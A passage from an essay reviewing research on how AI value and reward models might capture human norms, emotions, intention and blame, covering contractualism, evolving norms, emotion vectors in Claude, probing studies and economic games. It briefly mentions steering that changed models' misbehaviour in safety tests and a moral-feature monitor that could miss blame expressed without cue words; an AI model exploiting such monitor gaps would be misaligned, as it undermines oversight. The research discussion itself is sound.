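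In their model, the brain works somewhat like a language model. It gathers memories and perceptions into a kind of text and continues it with what is likely to come next. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. The model never computes a score for either fruit. It can account for Sen's dinner guest because "there is one apple left" is part of the text.

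Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. Imagine editing someone's memories so that everyone had always greeted each other with "duck duck duck" instead of "hello". If the person would then say "duck duck duck" too, the greeting is a convention. A norm is behaviour that a widely shared convention of approval or disapproval encourages. They call such expressions of approval or disapproval sanctions. A person is sensitive to a disapproving sanction if

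P(action | memories that include the rebuke) < P(action | the same memories without it)

A person can learn a norm from hearing gossip about someone else, without being rebuked themselves. This lets a community teach the norm to people who have never broken it.

Sanctions can also depend on why someone failed. Among the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya, the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told people stories about a warrior who contributed too little to a cattle raid. Listeners endorsed punishments such as criticizing him or refusing to let a daughter marry him more often when he was a coward than when he lacked skill. The other fighters lost his help in both cases, but he had broken a norm only if he was a coward.

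Maya may ask what a nurse does after a medication error. The hospital's written policy probably requires her to report it, but the ward may have an unwritten norm of keeping quiet. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour where everyone drives at 75. They expect people usually to follow the unwritten norm when there is no chance of punishment. Their theory predicts that on a ward where staff shun anyone who reports a colleague, Maya will stay silent and feel that she has behaved properly.

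That may be an accurate prediction about nurses, but it is a poor standard for the assistant. The theory partly avoids this problem because the assistant's role differs from Maya's. The assistant isn't Tom's friend, and a good record-keeper keeps true records. But a developer still has to decide whether the assistant should learn that role from the ward, the hospital or the wider profession.

### What everyone affected would agree to

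Contractualism is the view that people should act on principles that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Gathering them all to negotiate is usually too slow and expensive. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems use shortcuts to approximate the agreement, as people seem to do. Following an existing rule takes the least effort. Asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way takes more, and simulating the negotiation takes more still. For new problems with high stakes, the people concerned may have to meet and bargain.

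To measure how good an agreement is, Levine and colleagues suggest multiplying together each person's gain compared with having no agreement. The system should then choose the method with the highest expected value of

(gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × …) − cost of the method

We can try this on Maya's case with invented numbers. Without an agreement, the error might still be discovered, and Tom could lose his job, so even he can gain from a report if the hospital doesn't punish honest mistakes.

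| Arrangement | Tom's gain | Maya's gain | Patient's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the error | 8 | 2 | −3 | 7 | None, because the patient would refuse |
| Report it, with no punishment for an honest slip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Adding up gains and losses favours hiding the error, since Tom's relief outweighs the patient's loss, but bargaining rules it out because the patient would never agree. If simulating the negotiation reduces the benefit by 2 and following the rule "record every error" reduces it by 0.1, the rule is the better method here, because it gives the same answer with a net benefit of 5.9 instead of 4.

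Rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. Suppose Tom has typed the wrong dose into the record and gone into surgery, and another nurse is about to act on it. Hospital rules forbid Maya to change a colleague's entry, but everyone would want her to correct it, including Tom, whom the rule protects. An assistant that treated the rule as a stand-in for an agreement could help her correct the entry and flag the change.

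Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file when the research collaborator who owns it can't be reached. Half were easy cases, where following the rule gave the best result, and half were hard cases, where breaking it benefited everyone. Models told to rely on rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases, but often failed on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method first fell in between, usually following rules in easy cases and simulating a negotiation more often in hard ones.

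The experiment shows that a simple instruction can make models spend effort on the cases that need it. It is weaker evidence that their answers were right. The researchers wrote the cases and set the correct answers by asking what the parties would agree to, so a model instructed to ask the same question had an advantage. Models with no special instructions were reasonably accurate, and the smallest model benefited most from being told to choose a method.

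### Writing the norm into the option

Utility theorists reply that Sen described the options too crudely. With one apple in the basket, the guest can take the last apple or take nothing. With two, the guest can also take an apple and leave one for someone else. A single ranking can explain both choices: the guest most prefers taking an apple and leaving one, then taking nothing, then taking the last apple. The same reply applies to the trustee, who ranks "risk my own money" above "risk my niece's".

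This works, but it can make the theory too flexible to predict choices. Two choices can contradict each other only if the same options appear in both. If a description may include the whole menu, an apple from a basket of one and an apple from a basket of two become different goods, and no choice can contradict another. Someone who takes an apple on Monday and refuses one on Tuesday can be described as wanting Monday apples but not Tuesday apples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, without further limits, we can always invent a utility function that assigns a value of one to exactly what the person did. A theory this flexible, like a utility function over whole histories, is compatible with any next choice.

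A careful utility theorist will therefore limit what a description may include. The guilt formula for the taxi tip adds only what the driver expects, and experiments could prove the formula wrong. The philosopher John Broome proposed a more general limit, that two outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, the last apple differs from other apples because taking it is rude, but an apple on Monday doesn't differ from one on Tuesday. That seems right, but to apply the test we must already know that rudeness is a reason and the day of the week isn't, so the utility function records a judgement reached by thinking about norms.

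Giving a norm a score lets any large enough benefit justify breaking it. A hospital's rule against opening patients' files should give way when a patient is unconscious and the doctors need to check for allergies, but not when a journalist offers enough money. If opening a file simply subtracts 5 points, any benefit worth 6 will justify it, and a penalty high enough to rule out taking the bribe may also stop the doctors. A modeller can score the two cases differently, but must first decide which reasons justify breaking the rule.

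The alternatives don't avoid scores altogether. Levine and colleagues multiply utilities, and Leibo and colleagues concede that their concepts could be translated into rewards and claim only that their account is simpler. Sen's argument rules out a fixed score for outcomes alone, which is what the simplest value models learn. It leaves open a score that also depends on the available options, the chooser's role and the relevant norms, provided that someone supplies that information.

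### Whose norms

A community can agree on a norm and still be wrong. Leibo and colleagues say that appropriate does not mean good, and give the example of slavery, which people once treated as appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer more often than men for necessary but thankless tasks, and that others ask them more often. An assistant that learned who usually takes the minutes might keep asking women to do it.

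Leibo and colleagues would let different communities shape different assistants, so that one for comedy writers can swear and one for a kindergarten can't. This works well when the people who set the norms are the ones who live with them. But Maya's patient doesn't belong to the ward's community, and the ward's norm of silence is partly against patients' interests.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected, including the patient, agree on the standards. They don't think a majority vote is enough. If most raters fail to notice a slur, an AI system trained on their average judgement will repeat it, so they suggest giving more weight to the people it harms most. Similarly, most users might enjoy a system that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. Where real negotiation is impractical, designers would have to work out what people would agree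 to.

Relying on agreement has its own problem because people bargain from unequal positions. Suppose two people can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split, and we choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. If both would get nothing without a deal, each gets 50. If one would get 60 without a deal and the other nothing, the first gets 80 and the second gets 20. This formula accepts the starting positions even if they came from past injustice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the starting position must itself be fair, or that people must justify the terms on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Both replies rely on a moral judgement that bargaining was supposed to help us reach.

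Even a fair procedure needs more information than people's favourite options. Leibo and colleagues point out that people tend to say "this is how we do it here" and rarely mention their second choice. Half the nurses on a ward might say that they should always report a colleague's error, and half that they never should. Nearly all of them might accept giving the colleague a day to report it first. A model that learned only from what the nurses said would miss this compromise, and might treat the two stated positions as the only options.

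### Following norms that change

Norms can change quickly. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of the group. Laws can change norms too. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so researchers could show that legalisation itself shifted people's attitudes.

An assistant that learns a person's values and then holds on to them could slow such changes down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this risk mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps an estimate of their values. At every step, the person moves a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit current conditions, and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate. The assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way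 towards the person's current values. Other people and random exploration also have an influence.

If we leave those last two influences out and let conditions drift at a steady speed v, the equations imply that people trail behind by

gap = v × (1 + α/λ) / w

If conditions move 1 unit per step and w is 0.5, the gap settles at 2 without an assistant's influence. With α at 0.5 and a slow assistant whose λ is 0.25, it grows to 6. If the assistant learns twice as fast, the gap falls to 4. An assistant can therefore make people lag further behind changing conditions just by reflecting who they used to be. If the nursing profession moved towards reporting errors openly, an assistant with an outdated picture of Maya might keep influencing her to stay silent about them.

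People in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them. This can create what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which a person and an assistant gradually lose touch with the world together, and the person sees no reason to stop using the assistant. The researchers conclude that keeping the strength of alignment fixed risks locking values in, and that a more adaptive approach may reduce that risk.

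These results come from equations and simulations, and they depend on the assumption that closely aligned assistants pull people towards their recorded values. The model also treats fitting in with current conditions as success, so it would give an early abolitionist in a slaveholding society a low score. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this, and say that resisting social change or pressure can be a moral necessity.

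A system that adapts to changing norms, but shouldn't accept every change, needs a way to tell improvement from drift. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. For instance, respect for the listener might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. By this standard, a hospital ward that stops recording errors because the next ward did has not improved its norm. It would probably be an improvement to stop punishing honest mistakes so that more people report them, although a patient harmed by such a mistake might disagree.

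## Language models learning emotion, intention and blame from human text

All the approaches so far need someone to work out how emotion or social standing affects people's choices before a value model can allow for it. Economists choose the terms, modellers specify the biases, Byrnes guesses at the brain's rewards, and designers collect the norms. Some researchers think nobody needs to do this work. Novels, court reports and online quarrels are full of people taking offence, saving face and blaming one another, so a machine that learns to predict such writing has to learn something about how people do this.

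In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi by further training a language model on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. It gave sensible verdicts on many new cases, but users soon found that rewording a case could reverse the verdict.

Today's language models learn most of what they represent about people from ordinary text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and is adjusted to make the token that actually came next more probable. Suppose that in many stories a colleague leaves a character's name off a report, half the time on purpose and half the time by accident. The character gets angry in 90% of the deliberate cases and 10% of the accidental ones. A model that ignores intention can do no better than to give anger a probability of 50% every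 time. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what came next, so this model's penalty averages 0.69. A model that tracks intention can give anger a probability of 90% in the deliberate cases and 10% in the accidental ones, which lowers its average penalty to 0.33. Training can therefore teach a model to distinguish deliberate slights from accidents without anyone programming in the difference.

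Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) makes the same argument about emotion, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a guilty character makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Byrnes, too, expects language models to pick up through imitation some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people.

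The argument gives a good reason to expect that language models represent these influences, but a value model must also predict their effects and give them the right weight. Success at one of these three tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to write to an employee who missed a deadline, and mentions that the employee was in hospital. The model may represent the fact that the employee wasn't to blame, and correctly predict that a reprimand would hurt, but still write the reprimand. It could also go too far the other way and cancel the project to spare the employee's feelings.

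### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The most detailed evidence on representation comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models when they began. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for every token it processes. A particular pattern in these numbers, called a vector, can represent a concept.

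To find vectors for emotions, the researchers started with 171 words such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average, which left what distinguished the frightened stories, for example, from the rest. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

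Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors might have captured only its stock phrases. The researchers therefore tested them on large collections of other documents, and each vector was most active on passages that expressed the matching emotion. In another check, they varied the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The rest of the message stayed the same, so the vectors must have depended on what the dose meant.

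The researchers then tested whether the vectors were related to Claude's preferences. They listed 64 activities and asked Claude which it would rather do in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. From the 4,032 answers they gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess that follows the same logistic rule as Bradley-Terry. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

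These correlations might only mean that pleasant activities are described in pleasant words. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used a technique called steering, adding a vector to the model's activations while it processed half of the activities but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the chess scale, if the model would otherwise choose an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15% after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated most strongly with preferences also shifted them most. Steering with some emotion vectors also changed how often the model misbehaved in safety tests.

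But these preferences are Claude's, or more exactly those of the assistant character that Anthropic trained the model to play. Nobody in this experiment asked the model what people want. Claude might rank formatting tables low and still correctly predict that an accountant with a deadline would be delighted to have them formatted. The results show that emotion concepts help to produce a model's own choices, but not how well the model would score outcomes for someone else, which is what a value model must do.

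The vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, which is not always the assistant's. While Claude is writing a story, they track the character's emotion, and afterwards they may return to the assistant's. In a test with 12 messages from imaginary users, on subjects such as a dead dog, a stolen promotion or a daughter's first steps, the vectors that fit each situation became active just before the reply. The "loving" vector also became active in all 12 cases, as if in preparation for a kind answer. To read a user's feelings from these activations, an engineer would have to separate them from the assistant's response.

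Anthropic also reports that the vectors come from pretraining, which supports the idea that human text is enough to produce them. Later training as an assistant made "gloomy" and "reflective" activate more, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less. As the researchers stress, none of this shows that Claude feels anything.

### Predicting how someone feels

Language models have done well on direct tests of how well they predict emotions. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) compared GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 with 567 people on 1,280 scenarios. The models agreed with people's intuitions about as well as people agreed with one another, and sometimes better. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with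 56% for people in the original validation studies.

A model could get such answers right by associating situations with emotions, such as funerals with sadness and prizes with joy. Appraisal theory requires more, because people can appraise the same event differently. In *Split or Steal*, a player who split and lost everything may be angry at the opponent for stealing or may regret having been so trusting, depending partly on whom the player holds accountable.

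*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) turned this game into 432 short stories, some of which replaced the game show with a business deal or a relationship. The stories varied the outcome, whether the main character thought it fair, and whom that character held accountable. Three small open models and OpenAI's o3-mini had to pick the character's main emotion from six. Their choices matched the predictions of appraisal theory 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Fairness and the outcome affected the models' ratings a good deal, but accountability had almost no effect. One model rated anger high whenever the story mentioned unfairness, regardless of the outcome. But the correct answers came from theory rather than from people, and much stronger models have since appeared.

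Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and real events in *CAREBench*. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional experiences. The people who had lived through them explained how they had seen the situation, including who was accountable for it, rated it on 22 scales and named their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to work out the same things from the story. The stronger models matched or beat the strangers on some tasks, but they were worse at explaining how people had seen their situations and had difficulty recognising positive emotions.

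Sun and colleagues also looked for cases in which a stranger had appraised the event quite differently from the person involved. They gave the models each explanation in turn and checked whether the predicted emotions changed as the human ratings did. The models that were best at predicting emotions were not always the most responsive to this change, which suggests that some of them rely on associations. The evidence on the models' explanations is weaker because Sun and colleagues scored them by their similarity to what people had written, so a sound explanation in different words could score lower.

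People also feel differently about an event depending on their part in it. Someone who drives a flatmate to the airport at five in the morning may disagree with the flatmate about how much thanks the lift deserves. In *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 48 Chinese students 24 everyday stories about help, told from either the helper's or the recipient's side. Students rated the recipient's gratitude 0.756 points higher when the story was told from the recipient's side. Chen, Chu and colleagues then gave the same stories to 12 models from six companies. The models' gaps ranged from 0.047 to 0.727 points, and 11 of the 12 were clearly smaller than the students'.

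The same models responded strongly to the situation. Students rated the need for help 1.325 points higher when it was pressing than when someone had already met it, and the models' ratings differed by 1.159 to 1.825 points. Stating an identity in the prompt barely helped with perspective. It widened the models' gap between perspectives by 0.10 points on average, but that gap had been 0.44 points too small.

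A few dozen students from one country are a narrow benchmark, but the result suggests a specific weakness. The models represent what the help was worth, but their estimates change too little when the person judging it changes. A value model always has to judge from someone's point of view. If it estimates nearly the same gratitude due from the flatmate's side as from the driver's, it will miss the resentment that builds between them.

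### What the sender wanted

Someone who shares a photograph of their first birdhouse may want congratulations but get suggestions for the roof. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, examined whether language models make this mistake because they fail to represent what the sender wants or because they represent it but don't use it in their replies.

Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. The messages in each pair differed only in one sentence, where the sender either took pride in the work or asked for blunt criticism. Both then ended with the same words, which presented the finished object. To tell the two intentions apart, Kwon used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Kwon trained it on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth.

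In all six open models that Kwon tried, the probe identified the intention perfectly at its best layer, while a classifier that used only the words of the message did no better than chance. The probe worked almost as well on two models that had only been pretrained, so human text was again enough for models to learn this. When the sender implied a wish without stating it, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, though the words alone also partly revealed the intention. For example, a birthday present for the sender's mother implies a wish for appreciation, and a portfolio piece implies a wish for scrutiny.

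The replies were less reliable. When senders wanted recognition, three of the six models withheld unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon steered the three weaker models with a vector closely tied to the intention, which raised their rates to between 85% and 98%. For one of them, steering worked as well as telling it what the sender wanted.

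A probe alone shows only that a classifier can extract some information, which the model may never use. The steering experiment is stronger evidence that these models represent the sender's intention in a form that could guide their replies but often doesn't. At full strength, though, the steering vector could override a sender who had asked for criticism, so it isn't yet a complete fix. The failures occurred only in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are tiny by current standards, and two other models of that size did well. Researchers can't run this experiment on the leading closed models unless they work for the companies that build them, so this work doesn't show whether those models also fail to use what they represent about intention.

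Because of this gap, a value model can have good internal knowledge and still give poor scores. A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may already represent what the sender wanted, but its scores will reflect that only if training makes them depend on that representation.

### When harm makes an act seem intentional

Blame adds a complication because people do not always decide what someone intended before they judge how bad the action was. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman whose decision has a side effect, harmful in one version and helpful in the other. In both versions, the chairman foresees the side effect and doesn't care about it. People were more likely to say he caused it intentionally when it was harmful. Philosophers call this the side-effect effect or the Knobe effect.

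*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested language models on 80 stories of this kind. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional the side effect was, from 0 to 10. In an earlier experiment, 22 people rated 20 of the stories, averaging 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a difference of 3.15. The table gives the difference between the models' harmful and helpful ratings before and after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

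| Model | After pretraining only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The middle column is evidence against the view that predicting human text is sufficient. Human writing presumably contains this asymmetry, yet models with only pretraining barely showed it. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that models learn the pattern in pretraining, which doesn't require consistent judgements, and that fine-tuning then makes them express it. The way the asymmetry was measured may also partly explain the result. Models with only pretraining haven't been trained to answer questions with a number, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what they represent.

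The largest model, in the last row, makes a different kind of error. Its difference is in the same direction as people's but almost twice as large. The comparison is rough because 22 people rated only a quarter of the stories, but a company that used this model to predict public reaction to an accident might expect far more accusations of intent than it would get.

Raimondi and colleagues treat the effect as a bias, and they removed most of it in each of the three mid-sized models by replacing the activations of a single layer with those from the pretrained version. The difference fell to 0.03 or less, and scores on general tests changed little. Whether to remove the effect depends on what the model is for. A model that predicts whom a jury will blame needs to reproduce the Knobe effect because jurors show it too, but removing it may help a model that has to work out what the chairman was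 trying to achieve.

Averages also hide how much people differ. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the chairman's story hundreds of times. The model assigned the harmful chairman the highest degree of blame in every run, and the helpful one the highest degree of praise in 516 of 520. People would not agree so uniformly. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Sun and colleagues found in 2026 that models still failed to capture how much observers differ in their appraisals. A single confident verdict misrepresents a community that is evenly split over whether to forgive an act.

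### Is there a moral part?

If a language model had a separate component for moral judgement, engineers could read its judgements directly or adjust its influence. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) argue in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that earlier searches for such components lacked the right controls. For example, when a model completes the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that changes the answer might be responding to the moral content, to any request to judge someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally".

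Liga and colleagues separated these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases that differed by only a few words, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". One set of pairs involved morality, another involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third described good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators confirmed the categories without knowing which one each pair was meant to belong to. The researchers showed each pair to 14 open models, with and without the word "morally".

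The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An initial search had identified ten heads in each model that seemed to process moral content. The researchers copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the answer changed. With the word "morally" present, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads weakened the model's preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter in both cases.

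These models therefore use largely the same components to evaluate a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. The heads seem to serve evaluation in general, since they also mattered for phrases in which something good or bad simply happened to a person. Most of the internal features that had seemed to mark moral content in a second search responded much more to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt than to what the phrase was about.

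The models represented the difference between a moral wrong and a breach of manners. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. But their verdicts depended little on this information. When Liga and colleagues removed it from eight of the models, the preference for the better phrase in a moral pair weakened by only 2% to 11% in seven of them.

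Using the same components to judge morals and manners is not in itself a defect. Some psychologists think people also judge both with one general capacity, and a shared component could still score theft as much worse than rudeness. The finding about cue words is more worrying, because much of the blame in human writing is expressed without moral vocabulary, as when a character "let her take the fall". A monitor built on a feature that relies on such words could miss it. The tests used only short phrases and models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may be organised differently.

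Other studies show that models can give a factor the wrong weight even when they represent it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant emotional pictures and stories to standard moral test questions. These shifted the models' judgements by more than 30%, even where the right answer was clear. Psychologists have found that irrelevant things, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, can affect people's moral judgements too. A model that learns from people's writing may pick up their susceptibility to mood as well as their understanding of it.

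An older comparison, reviewed by Chen, Chu and colleagues, used 206 stories from psychology papers to estimate how much each factor in them affected people's and models' judgements. Larger models agreed with people more often overall but did not weigh the individual factors in the same way. No model reproduced people's tendency to judge harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end. The models were GPT-4 and its predecessors, so the details are dated. The method is still good, because two judges can agree on most cases but disagree when a case separates the factors they rely on.

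Training on more human text will not necessarily correct how a model weighs intention against harm, because the people who write that text weigh them differently. A judge may excuse a driver who hit a child he could not have seen, while the child's parents never do. A model that predicts both reactions accurately has learned two ways of weighing intention against harm, and someone still has to choose which one the value model should use.

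### Values or surface features

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, even if the wait is longer. By coincidence, all of them are family doctors. An assistant that has learned to favor family doctors, rather than doctors who explain the treatment, would recommend a brusque family doctor over a specialist who explains things well.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model predicts a user's choices from deep values or from shallow features. It first gives the model examples of the user's choices in which a deep value always goes with a shallow feature. For instance, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The benchmark then swaps the pairing, and the model must predict whether the user would choose a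 tool that avoids harm and uses informal language or one that promotes justice and uses formal language.

The values came from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values, and volunteers confirmed that these values seemed deeper than the stylistic features. Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and individual models scored from 23% to 40%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average to 25%, apparently because the stylistic features kept appearing in their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to go by the deeper value raised the average to only 33%.

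These scores look damning, but the examples fit both explanations equally well. Bayes' rule gives

P(value | examples) / P(style | examples) = [P(examples | value) / P(examples | style)] × [P(value) / P(style)]

If the user is equally likely to make these choices for the sake of the value or the style, the ratio in the first brackets is 1 however many examples there are. The prediction then depends entirely on the model's initial assumption. This fits the finding that 40 examples produced the same result as five. On this reading, the 30% measures an initial assumption that users of AI tools care more about style than about moral duties. It isn't absurd to assume this about someone choosing software, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable.

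The low score under explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because those instructions made clear what to look for. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the models had trouble inferring which value lay behind the choices, since they did well at matching options to named values. It is unclear how well people would do. In a related check, volunteers predicted choices correctly 91% of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred.

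The benchmark also has limits as evidence about value models. It tests what an already trained language model infers from examples in its prompt, whereas a reward model learns by adjusting its parameters to thousands of comparisons. The newest of the nine models tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and no results for later models seem to have appeared, so the 30% figure should not be taken to describe current systems.

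Research suggests that trained reward models have the same underlying problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of comparisons in which size and colour always vary together. Even if the person cared only about size, a reward model can fit every comparison by scoring colour, and it then fails when the colours change. The same could happen with social influences. If the kinder of two answers is always the longer one, a reward model may learn to score length instead of kindness.

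In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and trained copies of four open models on one value at a time. They then gave each copy dilemmas in which two values conflicted. Training reliably strengthened the intended value, but it also strengthened or weakened others.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's activations as it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained. These models were trained to act on values, not to score other systems as reward models do, but the result suggests that correcting the weight given to one value could change others in ways that are hard to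 predict. The paper cites earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tries to distinguish the wanted feature from others that occur with it by attaching a reason to each comparison. If a person says they chose an object because it was bigger, the training process can favour size over colour. Because the reasons added information that the choices did not contain, reward models trained this way were much less prone to confuse such features, and they could apply the same reasons to new tasks without further comparisons.

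## Whether choices reveal the motives behind them

People's reasons for their choices can help train a reward model because choices alone don't fully reveal the motives behind them. Someone building a value model wants to know what influenced a choice, and whether that influence is something the person values or a bias that pulled them away from what they value. Experiments can often identify the influence, for instance by testing whether people act differently when nobody is watching. But behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, can't show which influences are values.

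### An audience the learner ignores

Suppose a player in the television game Split or Steal faces a pot of 100 and thinks the other player will split half the time. This player also dislikes inequality as Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes, with a weight of 0.2 on being behind and 0.4 on being ahead.

If the player splits, half the time both take 50, which is worth 50 to the player. The other half, the opponent takes all 100, which is worth 0 − 0.2 × 100 = −20. The average is 15. If the player steals, half the time they take 100 but dislike being so far ahead, which is worth 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 60. The other half, both steal and get nothing, which is worth 0. The average is 30, so in private the player steals.

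If the player is on television and values being seen to split at 20, splitting is worth 35 in total. Stealing is still worth 30, so the player splits.

A learner that leaves out the audience must explain this choice by money and inequality alone. Stealing is worth 50 − 50β, where β is the weight on being ahead. Even if the learner has the other weight right, splitting is worth more than stealing only when β is above 0.7. The learner therefore infers that the player strongly dislikes being ahead, and wrongly predicts that they would split in private too. Watching more episodes would only make it more confident, because every episode has an audience.

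The learner could also explain the choice by the player's beliefs. If the player was 90% sure that the opponent would split, a β of just over 0.52 is enough to explain the choice. One public choice could therefore come from a strong sense of fairness, a wish to look fair, or a weaker sense of fairness combined with trust in the opponent.

Fehr and Schmidt assume, and repeat in a later survey of the field, that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead. The player in this example breaks that assumption. If the assumption holds, stealing beats splitting by at least 25 when the opponent splits half the time, whatever the weights. A learner that kept to the assumption could not explain the player's choice to split by a dislike of inequality, so its designers would have a reason to look for an influence they had left out.

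### Leaving quietly

Experiments show that real people behave like this player. In a dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The average gift is usually 20% to 30% of the money, which looks like kindness.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University to divide 10 dollars between themselves and another person. The students knew that the other person would read the instructions afterwards and find out what they had done. After the students had decided, but before the other person knew anything, the researchers unexpectedly offered each student the option to take 9 dollars and leave. The other person would then get nothing and never learn about the game.

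Someone who cares only about money should turn the offer down, because they could keep all 10 dollars. Someone who also cares about the other person's earnings should turn it down too, because they could keep 9 dollars and give away 1. Yet 11 of the 40 students took the offer.

These students might have wanted to escape a hard decision, or thought that the researchers expected them to leave. Dana and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with a private version, in which the other person would receive any gift as an unexplained extra payment. Both motives would apply just as much in private, but only 1 of 24 students left the private game, compared with 9 of 21 in the ordinary one. The students who left the ordinary game seem to have wanted to avoid the other person's expectations.

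Across both ordinary games, 43 students had planned to give something, and 17 of them left when they could. All 43 would have looked generous from their first decisions alone. The other 26 stayed and gave, as did 13 of the 24 students in the private game, where nobody could have blamed them for keeping everything. The samples are small, but they suggest that some people give out of concern for others and some out of concern for how they look, and the gift alone doesn't show which motive a person had.

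Li and Cox found a similar effect in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, which compared two versions of a trust game with identical payoffs. More people betrayed their partner's trust when the partner would not clearly see the betrayal.

### Telling the neighbours

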